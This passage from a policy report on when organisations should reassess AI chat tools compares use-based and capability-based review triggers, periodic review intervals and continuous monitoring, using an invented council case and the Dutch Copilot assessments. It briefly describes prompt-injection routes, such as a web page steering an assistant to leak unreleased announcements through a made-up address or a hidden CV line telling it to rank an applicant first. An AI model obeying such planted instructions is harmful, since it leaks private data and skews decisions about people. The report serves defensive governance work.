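The best approach is for the capability to trigger the review and the context to decide its outcome. The Singapore framework does roughly this, since its impact score reflects that an invented fact may be tolerable in marketing copy but unacceptable in legal work. The drawback is that the organisation sets its own threshold. If the coding agent's owners had set the likelihood threshold at 4, they would have excluded every risk that scored 3 without making the agent any safer.

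Context is a weaker excuse in the case of prompt injection, where the danger depends little on what the officer asked.

### Features that arrive in pieces

Vendors can also divide a large change into small ones. A rule for "significant" features may never apply if a tool gains search in March, file access in May and automatic sending in July, each a modest change from the version before. This may be unintentional, since companies usually develop software in small steps.

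When OpenAI assessed ChatGPT agent, it considered the accumulated improvements and not just the latest one, which is a good way to catch risk that builds up over several updates. An organisation can do the same by comparing the tool with the version it last assessed instead of last month's version. The Rule of Two avoids the problem altogether because it covers everything the tool can do now.

Permission checks need more care because each accepted request changes the baseline for the next one. If a connector requests one extra permission a month and a busy administrator accepts each request, after a year it will have 12 permissions that the original review didn't cover, even though no single request looked unusual. Each request should list the changes since the original review as well as since the last update.

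A vendor or an outside developer can also spread capabilities across several connectors. For example, one connector might read mail and another post to a website, and neither request looks alarming on its own. The comparison has to combine the permissions of every connector the tool can use in the same session, including any added by the council's own staff.

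## One tool judged by both rules

The following case is invented. A city council approves a text-only assistant. The vendor then adds five capabilities in this order:

1. web browsing
2. code execution in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no network connection
3. memory of past conversations
4. a connector that lets the assistant read and send mail and edit files
5. background work between conversations

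The assistant keeps its existing capabilities when it gains new ones. A press officer uses it to draft press releases. A colleague in human resources (HR) pastes in CVs and asks it to rank the applicants.

Five updates and two uses, drafting and ranking applicants, make ten pairs to judge. The council's use-based rule requires a new review after an update if the use is on a high-risk list, which, like Annex III of the AI Act, includes ranking applicants but not drafting. For its capability rule, the council uses Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) and reviews the assistant if one session combines untrustworthy inputs [A], private data [B], and the ability to change state or communicate externally [C].

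The result depends on whether fetching a web page counts as communicating externally, so the table shows both readings.

| Update | Properties if a page fetch doesn't count | Properties if it does | Drafting press releases | Ranking applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browsing | A | A, C | No review | Use rule |
| Sandboxed code | A | A, C | No review | Use rule |
| Memory | A, B | A, B, C | Rule of Two, only if a fetch counts | Use rule, and Rule of Two if a fetch counts |
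| Mail and file connector | A, B, C | A, B, C | Rule of Two | Both rules |
| Background work | A, B, C | A, B, C | Rule of Two | Both rules |

The use rule covers 5 pairs. If a page fetch doesn't count, the Rule of Two covers 4 pairs, 2 of which the use rule also covers, so together the rules cover 5 + 4 − 2 = 7 and leave 3 uncovered. If a fetch does count, the Rule of Two covers 6 pairs, 3 of which the use rule also covers, so together they cover 5 + 6 − 3 = 8 and leave 2 uncovered.

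### When fetching a page sends data out

Meta's examples support both readings. Its imagined travel assistant searches the web and holds the user's private details, yet Meta says it can stay within the rule if a person confirms its actions and it visits only addresses that trusted sources return. Meta's research assistant sends requests to arbitrary addresses, and Meta counts that as property C. The two assistants differ in whether they can make up an address, which matters because a made-up address can carry data, as in EchoLeak.

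So the council could settle this by asking the vendor how browsing works. If the vendor won't say, the council should assume that a fetch counts. That assumption changes the total by only one pair, press releases after the memory update. Some developers are already cautious about fetching. According to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), Tencent's coding agent reads files without asking but needs approval for network requests.

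### The press office

After the first update, the press officer can ask the assistant to look up a recycling figure, and it may read a page that anyone could have written. That gives it property A, and property C if fetching a page counts. It still has no private data in Meta's sense, because Meta's research assistant example exempts information in the user's initial prompt. The Rule of Two therefore requires no review.

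Sandboxed code changes nothing in the table, because the program can't reach the network or alter anything outside its own environment.

Memory gives the assistant property B, because it can read past conversations, which include announcements the council hasn't yet released. An attacker could now use a web page to tell the assistant to put an unreleased announcement into a web address, but the announcement can get out only if the assistant can visit addresses it makes up.

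The connector adds property C under either reading, because the assistant has permission to send mail and change files. If the administrator limited the connector to reading, and a page fetch didn't count as communication, the Rule of Two would not require a review for any of the ten pairs, unless background work could itself send or change something.

Background work adds no new property, so its entry in the table is the same as the connector's, but the risk has grown. After the connector update, the council could have kept the assistant and required the officer to approve each email. Once the assistant works while the officer is away, approvals either delay the work or arrive in a batch that the officer skims. Meta concedes that background processes are hard to fit into the rule because human approval can be disruptive or ineffective.

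### The HR department

The use rule requires a review after each of the five updates because ranking applicants is high-risk. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, a law firm's summary of the European Commission's draft guidelines, lists tools that score, rank or shortlist candidates among the high-risk examples. Having a manager choose whom to interview may not change this, because a tool can be high-risk if it materially influences a person's decision (Angene, 2026, *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*).

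The updates would affect applicants in different ways. With browsing, the assistant could look up a candidate online and consider something irrelevant, or confuse two people with the same name. Code execution might make scoring more consistent, but it could repeat an error in every score. Memory could carry an opinion of someone from one vacancy to the next. The connector would let the assistant read applications straight from the inbox, including any hidden instructions in them, and background work could let it sort them and send rejections overnight.

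The use rule gives the same answer for all of these as it would have given before the first update. Under this rule, the council has to look at the recruitment use, but the rule doesn't help it decide what has changed since it last looked.

These cells are also open to doubt because CVs are private data, and a strict reader might say that pasting them in gives the assistant property B from the start. If a page fetch also counted, the Rule of Two would cover ranking after the browsing and code updates too, raising its total from 6 pairs to 8. The combined total would stay at 8 because the use rule already covers both pairs.

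### What each rule misses

The Rule of Two doesn't flag the HR colleague's original practice. The text-only assistant can't send anything or change records, so it never has all three properties, however many CVs the colleague pastes in. An applicant could still lose an interview because of a poor ranking, and another could cheat by hiding a line in a CV that tells the assistant to put it first. Meta says its rule doesn't protect against mistakes by the agent, or against what it calls lower-consequence results of prompt injection, such as misinformation in a response. In recruitment, a misleading response may be the main harm.

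The Responsible AI Institute, a non-profit, argues that changes in a tool's capabilities should trigger reclassification. This argument has the same problem, because the colleague could move from summarising CVs to ranking them without any change in what the tool can do.

The use rule misses the risk from the press officer's assistant after the last update. The assistant can read mail, search files and send messages while nobody is watching, but it is still used to draft press releases, which the list of uses treats as the safer of the council's two uses. Its mailbox is easy to attack because press offices publish their email addresses for journalists. A hostile message could make the assistant leak an unreleased announcement or send journalists a false one.

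Neither rule covers press releases after the browsing and code updates, or after the memory update if a fetch doesn't count. Mistakes are still possible there, but the press officer reads each draft before it goes out, and the rules are only useful if the council reviews some cells less closely than others.

### Someone has to report the use

The table assumes the council knows about both uses. An administrator can read about a new connector in the vendor's notes, but gets no notice when an HR colleague starts pasting in CVs. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) explains that the user of a multi-purpose tool determines its specific use.

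If the colleague tells nobody, the use rule triggers no reviews. The two rules together then cover only the Rule of Two's pairs, which is 4 instead of 7, or 6 instead of 8 if a fetch counts. The colleague may not be hiding anything, because asking for a quick comparison of some CVs doesn't feel like deploying a recruitment system. According to McCann FitzGerald, the Commission's draft also covers freelancers, so the press officer could move into the high-risk tier by asking the assistant to rank photographers for an event.

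Organisations can require staff to report high-risk uses. Stanford University IT treats HR functions as high-risk and requires staff to keep the data owner informed of the proposed use and any material changes. This helps only if staff recognise that their use is high-risk.

A capability review can also reveal an unreported use. When the connector arrives, a reviewer could ask each department how it uses the assistant before deciding which mailboxes to include. But if a page fetch doesn't count, the Rule of Two triggers that review only at the fourth update, and by then the colleague may have been ranking applicants since the day of approval.

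### Reviewing when either rule applies

The easiest way to combine the rules is to review the assistant whenever either one requires it. The council would then review 7 or 8 of its ten pairs. The share falls when most uses are ordinary. With eight uses, one of them high-risk, the council would do 5 reviews for the high-risk use and 2 or 3 for each of the others, which covers 19 or 26 of the 40 pairs. It could save time by reviewing one update for several uses at once.

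IMDA recommends both kinds of trigger. Its examples of changes that should start a review include modified tools and updated models, but also shifts in domain and business context, which would cover the move from press releases to recruitment. IMDA suggests lighter reviews for minor changes and an immediate new risk assessment for critical ones that affect high-stakes decisions. Lighter reviews reduce the work, but someone still has to decide which changes are minor.

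*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) applies similar logic to the risk tier. It scores a system from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including autonomy, memory, reversibility and data sensitivity, and a single 3 puts the system in the highest tier. The formula also uses the average score, but this can't change the result. The average reaches the threshold of 1.5 only if at least one score is 2 or more, and a single 2 already makes the system medium risk. Apart from a separate measure of autonomy, the highest score therefore determines the tier.

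Memory within a single session scores 2, so the council's assistant would start at medium risk as a text-only chat tool. Long-term memory scores 3, so the assistant would reach the highest tier at the third update at the latest, even for press releases. The connector and background work could not raise its tier further, although they probably add more risk than memory did.

Liu and colleagues argue that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one, which is reasonable for a tool that handles medical records. But under this rule, one disputed score can decide a tool's risk tier. In their examples, an agent that executes purchases and payments scores 1 for its authority to act, although their scale gives a 3 to full authority to execute transactions. A 3 would have moved the agent from medium to high risk. They acknowledge that scoring is subjective.

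Their framework also gives little weight to how a tool is used. A separate checklist includes credit decisions but not hiring, and it affects the recommended controls but not the tier. CVs might still score 3 as regulated data, which would put text-only ranking in the highest tier for a different reason.

### A grid of use and capability

The council could instead turn its table into a policy by writing a decision in each cell, such as "allowed", "allowed if a person approves each email" or "not allowed". When an update arrived, an administrator would only have to look up the cell. This works well for ten cells, but eight uses and five capabilities would require 40 decisions, and each new capability would add eight more.

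Several published grids leave out what a tool is used for. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* argues for separating what an agent can do from how independently it does it, since an agent that continuously reads data unprompted poses different risks from one that can write but needs approval each time. The blogger kenhuangus describes a nine-cell version in *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, with read and write access on one side and three levels of agency on the other. This grid would separate the connector from background work, but it would put the press officer's and the HR colleague's assistants in the same cell because neither side covers use.

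In IMDA's list of risk factors, the domain and use, access to sensitive data and the reversibility of actions affect how bad a failure would be. Autonomy, the complexity of the task and exposure to outside systems affect how likely one is. IMDA also treats an external provider as a source of risk when it limits the organisation's view of the agent, which would apply to most chat tools a council buys. The list gives no weights or thresholds, so two councils could fill in the same grid differently.

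A grid also covers each update separately unless its rows are cumulative. The council's rows are cumulative, but if another department had turned memory off and accepted the connector, no row would describe its assistant.

### Use sets the tier, capability sets the controls

A third design assesses uses and capabilities separately. The use determines how serious a failure would be, and each capability has its own list of controls. With two uses and five capabilities, the council would make seven decisions instead of one for each of the ten combinations. With eight uses, it would make 13 instead of 40.

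*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* comes close to this, and its guidance on impact treats hiring and performance assessment as more sensitive than office productivity. GovTech Singapore's *For AI Developers* has a team start by listing what its system does and matching each function to a capability. For example, sending emails autonomously counts as official communication. If one agent in a system has a capability, the whole system counts as having it. Xavier proposes that public bodies tier each use by type of risk, sector and how reversible an error is, alongside monitoring capabilities.

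Two companies in IMDA's case studies split the decision in other ways. Dayos, which automates office software, sorts IT requests by how severe and reversible a mistake would be and by whether a person can realistically review the work. Its agent handles about 60 per cent of requests itself, such as password resets. It needs an engineer's approval to act on another 30 per cent and doesn't touch the rest, such as security changes. This sorting is harder to copy in a chat tool, where requests don't come with a category.

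The drug company MSD instead starts from the agent's level of agency, and sends agents at the lowest levels through a light approval process. By default, it also restricts agents built into vendors' products to working within those products, which would have kept the council's assistant out of the council's mail. The light process could let text-only ranking through, unless reviewers noticed what it was used for or what data it involved.

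In *Toward Adaptive Categories*, Engin and Hand (2025) propose replacing fixed tiers with continuous tracking of decision authority, autonomy and accountability. Moving the assistant from drafting to ranking would presumably increase its decision authority even if its features stayed the same. *With Great Capabilities* calls the idea appealing but expresses doubt that organisations can measure these dimensions or set thresholds accurately.

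Separating use from capability can miss harms that arise only from a particular combination of the two. For the connector, the council's list might require a person to approve each outgoing email. This would protect the press officer's unreleased announcements, but it wouldn't stop an instruction hidden in an applicant's emailed CV from changing the ranking, because the assistant could do that without sending anything. The council would need a control specific to recruitment, such as leaving shortlisting and final selection to people, as the agents of the recruitment software company X0PA do. Even then, a recruiter who sees only the ranking may not notice the manipulation.

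The council could avoid much of this problem by using separate lists for ordinary uses and writing out every cell for high-risk ones. With eight uses, one of them high-risk, it would make 18 decisions (the 13 decisions plus five cells) instead of 40.

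## How periodic review works, and how long changes wait

The council's use rule and the Rule of Two both depend on someone noticing that the assistant, or what staff do with it, has changed. Periodic review is reassessment at fixed intervals, whether or not anyone has noticed a change. However, a capability that arrives the day after a review may be in use for a whole interval before anyone assesses it.

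### The review cycle

Suppose the council reviews its chat tool every January. The administrator lists the tool's current features, connectors, permissions and model, and a reviewer compares the list with the approval record. The vendor sends its latest documents on data storage and subcontractors. Departments report what they use the tool for, and the reviewer reads any complaints and incidents from the past year. The reviewer then rates the risks again and recommends renewing, narrowing or withdrawing the approval. Narrowing it might mean turning off a connector or barring a kind of data. The decision goes to a manager who has the authority to take any of these steps, and the new record includes the date of the next review.

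The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) require a business to assess the risks before it starts certain kinds of processing of personal information, with help from the employees who take part in the processing. The report must name the people who supplied information and those who approved it, except lawyers giving legal advice. Someone with a say in whether the processing goes ahead must approve the report. The business must also state its purpose specifically, so an entry as broad as the University of Chicago's for Copilot would probably not be enough.

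The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) requires federal agencies to have someone in the agency who took no part in developing a high-impact AI system review its impact assessment. Any comments go to the official who signs to accept the risk. If a high-impact use doesn't meet the minimum practices and has no waiver, the agency must stop using that function.

### Intervals and update duties in force

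In California, a business must review each risk assessment at least once every three years and update it after a material change, as soon as feasible and within 45 calendar days. A change is material if it creates new harms to people's privacy, makes known harms worse or more likely, or weakens a safeguard. The mail connector would probably qualify, because it makes unauthorised disclosure more likely even if the purpose stays the same.

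The 45 days run from the change, so a company could use the connector for six weeks before it had to finish the update. The rules also leave out many chat tools. They cover activities such as selling personal information, processing sensitive personal information, and using automated technology for significant decisions. A tool counts as automated only if it replaces human judgement or nearly does. A tool that ranks applicants falls outside that category if a manager understands the ranking, weighs other information and can overrule it. Government bodies are not businesses under the rules, so a Californian city council would be exempt. For processing that began before 2026 and continues, the first assessment is not due until 31 December 2027.

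The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets no fixed interval for reviews. It requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before processing that is likely to pose a high risk to people. Under Article 35(11), the organisation must then review, where necessary, whether its processing still matches the assessment, at least when the risk changes. A council that rated its chat tool low risk may have no DPIA to review, but it may need one if a new capability makes the processing high-risk.

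US agencies choose how often to reassess high-impact AI, but each impact assessment must include a schedule for periodic reassessment and requirements for reassessment after a significant modification. OMB counts a change in functionality that makes earlier evaluations misleading as a significant modification, which fits a text-only tool that gains an agent. Agencies must also renew any waiver every year and update their inventory of AI uses at least annually. The inventory covers ordinary uses too, so an agency can find out each year whether staff have started using a chat tool for something else.

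The EU's yearly review of Annex III covers the list of high-risk uses, not individual tools. According to the European Commission's *Article 112* page, the Commission must assess once a year whether the list needs amending. It must also review the eight areas the list covers by 2 August 2028 and every four years after that. The yearly duty lasts as long as the Commission's power to amend the list. Under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), that power runs for five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically unless the European Parliament or the Council objects.

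The first of these yearly reviews, the European Commission's *Report Adopted Pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), came out on 20 May 2026, almost 22 months after the Act entered into force. Officials consulted member states, received 547 responses to a public consultation and analysed incident databases. The main database listed 3,791 incidents between 1 January 2024 and 31 May 2025, so its newest incident was nearly a year old when the report came out, and the data ended before ChatGPT agent launched. Many member states thought it was too early to amend the list because the high-risk rules did not yet apply. The review could not have added "reading mail" in any case, since a new entry must fall within one of the eight areas and pose a risk at least equal to those already listed. After the Commission adopts an amendment, Parliament and the Council normally have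 three months to object, and can extend this by another three.

### The average wait

Suppose an organisation reviews a tool every *T* years and changes arrive evenly. A change that arrives just after a review waits almost *T* years, and one that arrives just before a review waits hardly at all. Every wait in between is equally likely, so the average is half the interval. If λ changes arrive each year, the number of unreviewed changes rises from zero after one review to λ*T* just before the next, and the average is half of that:

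*average wait = T ÷ 2*

*average number of unreviewed changes = λ × T ÷ 2*

The table assumes 24 capability changes a year. An Enterprise customer might have seen close to that number from ChatGPT, whose release notes contained about 40 such entries in a year, though not all of them reached every customer. The last column gives the chance that a scheduled review falls within a 14-day notice period, which is 14 divided by the number of days between reviews.

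| Reviews | Average wait | Unreviewed changes, on average | Unreviewed just before a review | Chance of a review within 14 days' notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every three years | 18 months | 36 | 72 | 1% |
| Yearly | 6 months | 12 | 24 | 4% |
| Quarterly | 6.5 weeks | 3 | 6 | 15% |
| Monthly | 2 weeks | 1 | 2 | 46% |

At 40 changes a year, the average number unreviewed would be 20 under yearly review and 5 under quarterly review.

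OpenAI gave about 14 days' notice for several features. GitHub's 28 days would double the chance that a scheduled review falls within the notice period, to 8 per cent for yearly reviews, 31 per cent for quarterly ones and 92 per cent for monthly ones. On average, a review that fell within a 14-day notice period would start halfway through it, leaving the reviewer a week to finish before the feature turned on. An organisation would have to review the tool every 14 days to be sure that a review fell within each notice period.

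The table also assumes that a review takes no time. In practice, a reviewer works from a feature list compiled on one day, and new features keep arriving during the review. If a review takes *D* years, the average wait becomes *T*/2 + *D*. If each review takes two months, the average number of unreviewed changes would rise from 12 to 16 under yearly review and from 3 to 7 under quarterly review. More frequent reviews therefore help less than the table suggests unless the organisation also makes them quicker. For the Commission's review of Annex III, *D* was nearly a year, counting from the end of its incident data.

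Most of the 24 changes will be minor. Suppose one in ten matters as much as the mail connector, which makes 2.4 a year. If these arrive at random, the chance that none has arrived by time *t* after a review is *e*^(−2.4*t*). Averaging over the whole cycle gives the chance that at least one important change is in use without a review:

*1 − (1 − e^(−2.4T)) ÷ 2.4T*

That is about 62 per cent at any given moment under yearly review and 25 per cent under quarterly review.

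### The Dutch assessments of Copilot

SURF, the IT cooperative for Dutch education and research, has repeatedly assessed Microsoft 365 Copilot with SLM, the Dutch justice ministry's team for managing large software suppliers. Privacy Company, a consultancy, helped SURF carry out the assessments, which cover the paid education version. That version can also search an institution's own documents and mail.

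| Result published | Risks | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 4 high, 7 groups of smaller risks | Do not use for now |
| September 2025 | 2 medium, 9 low | Consider limited use, with precautions |
| May 2026 | The 2 medium risks remain | Unchanged |

The first report was 213 pages long, according to the Dutch IT magazine Computable, and SURF promised to withdraw its negative advice if Microsoft took suitable measures against the four high risks. VO Council's *SURF advises against using Microsoft 365 Copilot for now* (2024) passed the warning on to school boards. SLM's *Memo M365 Copilot DPIA en FRAIA* (2025) said government organisations could not yet use Copilot in compliance with the rules, though this might change after talks with Microsoft. SLM had also paused a separate study of Copilot's effects on fundamental rights because evaluating this type of AI required additional methods.

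Long negotiations followed, according to PPC Land's *SURF downgrades Microsoft Copilot education risks to medium while privacy concerns persist*. By September 2025 Microsoft had taken or announced measures on all four high risks. Privacy Company's *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025) rated two of them medium: errors in the personal data that Copilot generates, and Microsoft's 18-month retention of pseudonymised usage data. It rated the other two low, but only for institutions that took their own precautions, such as writing a clear policy on generative AI and blocking Copilot's access to Bing. Because the ratings depended partly on web access being off, an institution that switched it on could no longer rely on them.

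Between the assessments, Microsoft also added a "Workplace Harms" filter, which is meant to stop Copilot from judging employees based on their workplace messages. Microsoft says it developed this protection in dialogue with works councils. Privacy Company still kept the two medium ratings, and one reason it cited was the lack of information about Copilot's filters and of any way to adjust them. A reviewer who looked only for new risks might have missed the new filter.

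SURF planned to reassess Copilot after half a year. Kimmijser (2026), in *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed*, announced the outcome for Microsoft on 27 May, eight and a half months after the September result. Microsoft had added Anthropic as a subprocessor, a subcontractor that handles customers' data, in January 2026, according to the consultant's blog post *Anthropic Becomes Microsoft Subprocessor* (2026). Even if the May reassessment covered Anthropic, the change had waited about four months, close to the formula's average for an interval of eight and a half months. cloudscout.one's *Enhanced M365 Copilot Memory* (2026), a copy of an entry in Microsoft's product plans, shows that Microsoft was also rolling out a Copilot memory feature that draws on work data. Institutions that relied on the September findings had no assessment of that feature when it arrived.

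### What a scheduled review catches

SURF's reviewers had time to examine what data Microsoft kept and for how long, which a list of features doesn't show. They also had bargaining power, because SURF's advice affected many customers at once. A single council reviewing the same product could have changed its own settings, but would have struggled to get Microsoft to change the ones Microsoft controlled.

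A fixed cycle also makes particular people responsible. In California, an executive must attest under penalty of perjury that the business has carried out its risk assessments, and the California Privacy Protection Agency or the state's attorney general can require the business to hand over the full reports within 30 days. The routine filing contains only numbers and categories, so it shows that the assessments took place but not how good they were.

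A yearly review also considers together all the small changes made since the last one. Comparing the tool with its original assessment brings in changes from earlier years too. California makes that comparison possible by requiring businesses to keep every version of the assessment for as long as the processing continues or for five years after the assessment, whichever is later.

A scheduled review can also find an unreported use, such as the HR colleague's ranking of CVs, even if the tool has gained no new capability. If reviews are yearly and the reviewer asks the right people, such a use goes undetected for six months on average and a year at most.

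### Stale findings, routine approval and cost

A review describes the tool as it was that day, but staff rely on the result until the next review. In April 2026, the consultant who wrote about Microsoft's new subcontractor pointed out that organisations that had not updated their assessments already had three months of incomplete documentation.

Reviewers can also get into the habit of approving. If the last five reviews of a tool found nothing serious, the person doing the sixth has little reason to look hard. The delay formula gives an average wait of *T* × (1/*p* − 1/2) if a reviewer notices each outstanding change with probability *p*. Under yearly review, the average change waits nine months if the reviewer notices 80 per cent of changes, and 18 months if the reviewer notices half. The real wait may be longer, because the formula assumes that each review has the same chance of catching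 a change, regardless of earlier misses, whereas a feature with no line on the review form is likely to be missed every time.

SURF reduced this danger by stating in advance what would change its advice. In 2024 it set the condition for withdrawing its negative advice, and in 2025 Privacy Company warned that the medium risks could become high again if Microsoft did too little. These commitments make the unchanged advice of May 2026 more informative than an ordinary renewal, although Microsoft's summary doesn't explain how the reviewers reached it.

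Staff time is the main reason not to review every tool monthly. *Konsekvensanalyse vedrørende databeskyttelse* (2026), the Danish government's assessment of Copilot by Økonomistyrelsen and Statens It, is 245 pages long, and the agencies issued this second version 12 weeks after the first. Most organisations would do far less. The consultant estimates that updating an existing assessment for the new subcontractor would take between half a day and a day. At that rate, a council with 30 AI tools would spend 15 to 30 working days a year on yearly reviews, 60 to 120 on quarterly ones and 180 to 360 on monthly ones. A full review, with interviews in each department, would take longer.

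Organisations can share some of the review work, as Dutch institutions do through SURF, but each still has to check its own settings and uses. A council could also review high-risk tools quarterly and the rest yearly. With three high-risk tools out of 30, it would do 39 reviews a year instead of the 120 needed to review every tool quarterly. But the chat tool it approved for drafting would be among the 27 reviewed yearly, although it may gain new capabilities faster than any of the others.

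## How continuous monitoring works, and how it compares with periodic review

Continuous monitoring means collecting signals about a tool's features, settings and behaviour between reviews, in practice usually daily or weekly. If the vendor adds a mail connector a month after the council's yearly review, monitoring could alert an administrator within days instead of eleven months later. Some signals cost nothing to collect, but others need extra software, licences or staff who can read logs.

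### Signals about what the tool can do

Vendor release notes usually give the earliest warning, often two to four weeks before a feature turns on. An administrator can read the notes, or a program can collect them and pick out entries about new capabilities.

The vendor's release notes describe its product rather than the council's account, and they contain only what the vendor chooses to announce. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) scored nine companies that sell access to their own models. Eight keep public release notes, but only two flag changes that matter for safety, and only two publish a feed that software can read. The companies document launches and price changes more reliably than changes to how an existing model behaves. One researcher did all the scoring and a co-author checked the evidence, so some scores are probably debatable.

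Administrator settings show which features are on in the council's own account. The council can save a copy of the settings on the day of approval and compare it with a fresh copy every night. This reveals a changed setting within a day, whether a colleague or the vendor changed it. An audit log is a weaker check by itself, because it may have no entry when a new default changes a setting that nobody has touched. Neither method detects a capability added under a setting that is already on, as happened when OpenAI placed text messages under Computer Use.

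A list of connectors and their permissions shows which data the tool can reach, and whether the combination now breaks the Rule of Two. The list is only as current as the last check, and it doesn't show what a connector does within its permissions. Unless it describes each action, it also misses changes the developer makes to existing actions. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, argue that the first compliance task for an agent's provider is an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. A council could keep a shorter version for the connectors it has enabled. Recording the affected people would remind a reviewer that the complaints mailbox contains letters from residents who never agreed to deal with an AI tool.

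### Signals about what the tool does

Action logs record events such as a mailbox search or a sent message. The first entry of a new kind is good evidence that a capability has arrived and is in use, even if the release notes didn't mention it. The entry may appear within minutes, but always after the action. An unused capability leaves no entries, and the record of an email doesn't show whether the events officer wanted it or a hidden instruction caused it. The entries may also be hard to assemble. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists logs scattered across separate systems among the obstacles to monitoring.

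Repeated behaviour tests put the same requests to the tool at intervals and compare the answers. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) propose that organisations write down what a model must do in their own application, group the test prompts by risk, and hold back an update if any group scores below its threshold. They tried this by hand with 25 coding prompts on seven Claude models, running each prompt three to five times. Database and login code held up well, but several newer models did worse on tasks that needed a strict output format.

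One database function passed every test with Claude Sonnet 4 and failed one the next day. Chishti and colleagues read this as a sign of an unannounced change, but the failure could also be chance, because they saw the same prompt pass in one run and fail in another.

The number of runs and the alarm threshold therefore matter. Suppose the council tests its tool by having it summarise old minutes that contain a resident's objection, which the tool normally includes 95 per cent of the time. If the council runs the test five times and treats any omission as an alarm, it gets a false alarm 23 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95⁵). If an update cuts the inclusion rate to 80 per cent, the test still misses the decline 33 per cent of the time (0.8⁵). Waiting for two omissions cuts false alarms to about 2 per cent but misses the decline 74 per cent of the time. More runs would improve both figures but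 take more work.

Administrators can also test for capabilities directly. Once a month, an administrator could ask the chat tool to open a test web page, recall an invented fact from a conversation the week before and send an email to a test mailbox, then check whether the email arrived. These tests need no help from the vendor, but they find only capabilities that somebody thought to test, and only for the account used.

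Incident reports come from staff, vendors' security notices and public databases. Unlike a feature list, they show which risks have turned into real harm or vulnerabilities. But they are slow. Researchers told Microsoft about EchoLeak in January 2025, but its customers didn't get an advisory until June. Participants in NIST's workshops said that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage and that companies have little incentive to report.

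### Detecting a changed model behind the same name

A provider can alter a model without changing its name or anything on the screen. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers in 2025 and went undetected for weeks, although they affected 16 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at the peak. Comparing a few answers by eye doesn't help much, because a model may word the same answer differently each time. Statistical tests check whether two batches of answers differ by more than chance would explain.

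Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, developed a cheap test of this kind. A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and it first assigns a probability to every possible token. Some services return the logarithms of the highest probabilities along with the text. The researchers send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply and record these log probabilities. The numbers vary slightly between identical requests, partly because the server is handling other people's requests at the same time. The researchers therefore repeat the request, average the numbers for each token and compare an earlier batch with a later one:

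*S = average over tokens of |earlier mean − later mean|*

They then pool the two batches, split the pool at random many times and calculate *S* for each split. If the model hasn't changed, the *S* from the original two batches should be similar to the values from the random splits. If only 1 per cent of the random splits produce an *S* at least as large as the original, chance is a poor explanation for the difference between the batches.

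In tests on 290 deliberately altered versions of five open-weight models, the method scored a changed model higher than an unchanged one about 92 per cent of the time, compared with 88 and 67 per cent for two alternatives. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year per model at GPT-4.1 prices, against $332 and $146 for the alternatives.

The researchers then checked 189 endpoints, the addresses through which software reaches a particular model, every hour for more than four months. An hourly test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would raise about 438 false alarms a year on a model that never changed. The researchers instead flagged a change only when the difference between consecutive days exceeded its recent average by at least 12 standard deviations and also passed a fixed minimum. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models,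 and none affected OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Most of the 37 remain suspicions, because of the four providers asked about earlier suspected changes, two declined to give details and two didn't reply.

The test works only where a service returns log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, 23 per cent of the reachable endpoints did. The 2026 paper, which shares several authors with the earlier one, describes a test that needs only the text of the reply. At the lowest setting for randomness, a model nearly always starts its reply to a given prompt with the same token. But for some prompts, which the researchers call border inputs, two tokens are tied as the most likely, and the reply sometimes starts with one and sometimes with the other. Even a slight change to the model tends to break the tie, after which the reply always starts with the same token.

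To find border inputs, the researchers send short random prompts three times each and keep those that get different replies. They record how often each token appears, and later measure the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between the old and new frequencies. If a reply goes from a 50–50 split to the same token every time, the distance is (0.5 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 0.5. But three replies from an unchanged 50–50 split agree a quarter of the time by chance, so one check of one prompt is weak evidence of a change. They therefore average the distance over up to five prompts, and count a change only when it rises above 0.5 and stays there for at least four days.

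| | Log probabilities | Border inputs |
|---|---|---|
| What the service must return | Probabilities of the likeliest tokens | Text only |
| Real services checked | 189, hourly, for over four months | 53, daily, for 23 days |
| Changes found | 37 suspected | 8 persistent |
| Cost of hourly checks, per endpoint | $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices | $0.52 a year at the average price of the 53 endpoints |

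A public record confirmed one of the eight changes. Together AI, a company that hosts other developers' models, had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger model.

Both tests show that something changed but not what, and the cause may be harmless, such as new hardware. Neither would detect the council's new mail connector, which belongs to the software around the model. They also work better for developers who call a model directly than for staff who use a chat window, which normally offers no log probabilities and no control over randomness. Testing the developers' version instead may not help, because Abraham and Bucknall found that none of the seven providers with both a chatbot and a developer service disclose which exact version runs the chatbot. The council would have to rely on behaviour tests such as the one with the old minutes.

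### Microsoft's inventory of unapproved AI

Organisations can also monitor for tools they never approved. Microsoft (2026) describes a Shadow AI page in the Microsoft 365 admin centre, which was still in preview in August. The page covers seven known apps and agents, including ChatGPT Desktop, Claude Desktop and the agent OpenClaw. Administrators can see when each one was first and last used, and how many people and devices use it. Customers who route their traffic through a Microsoft network product can also see how much data each one sends and receives.

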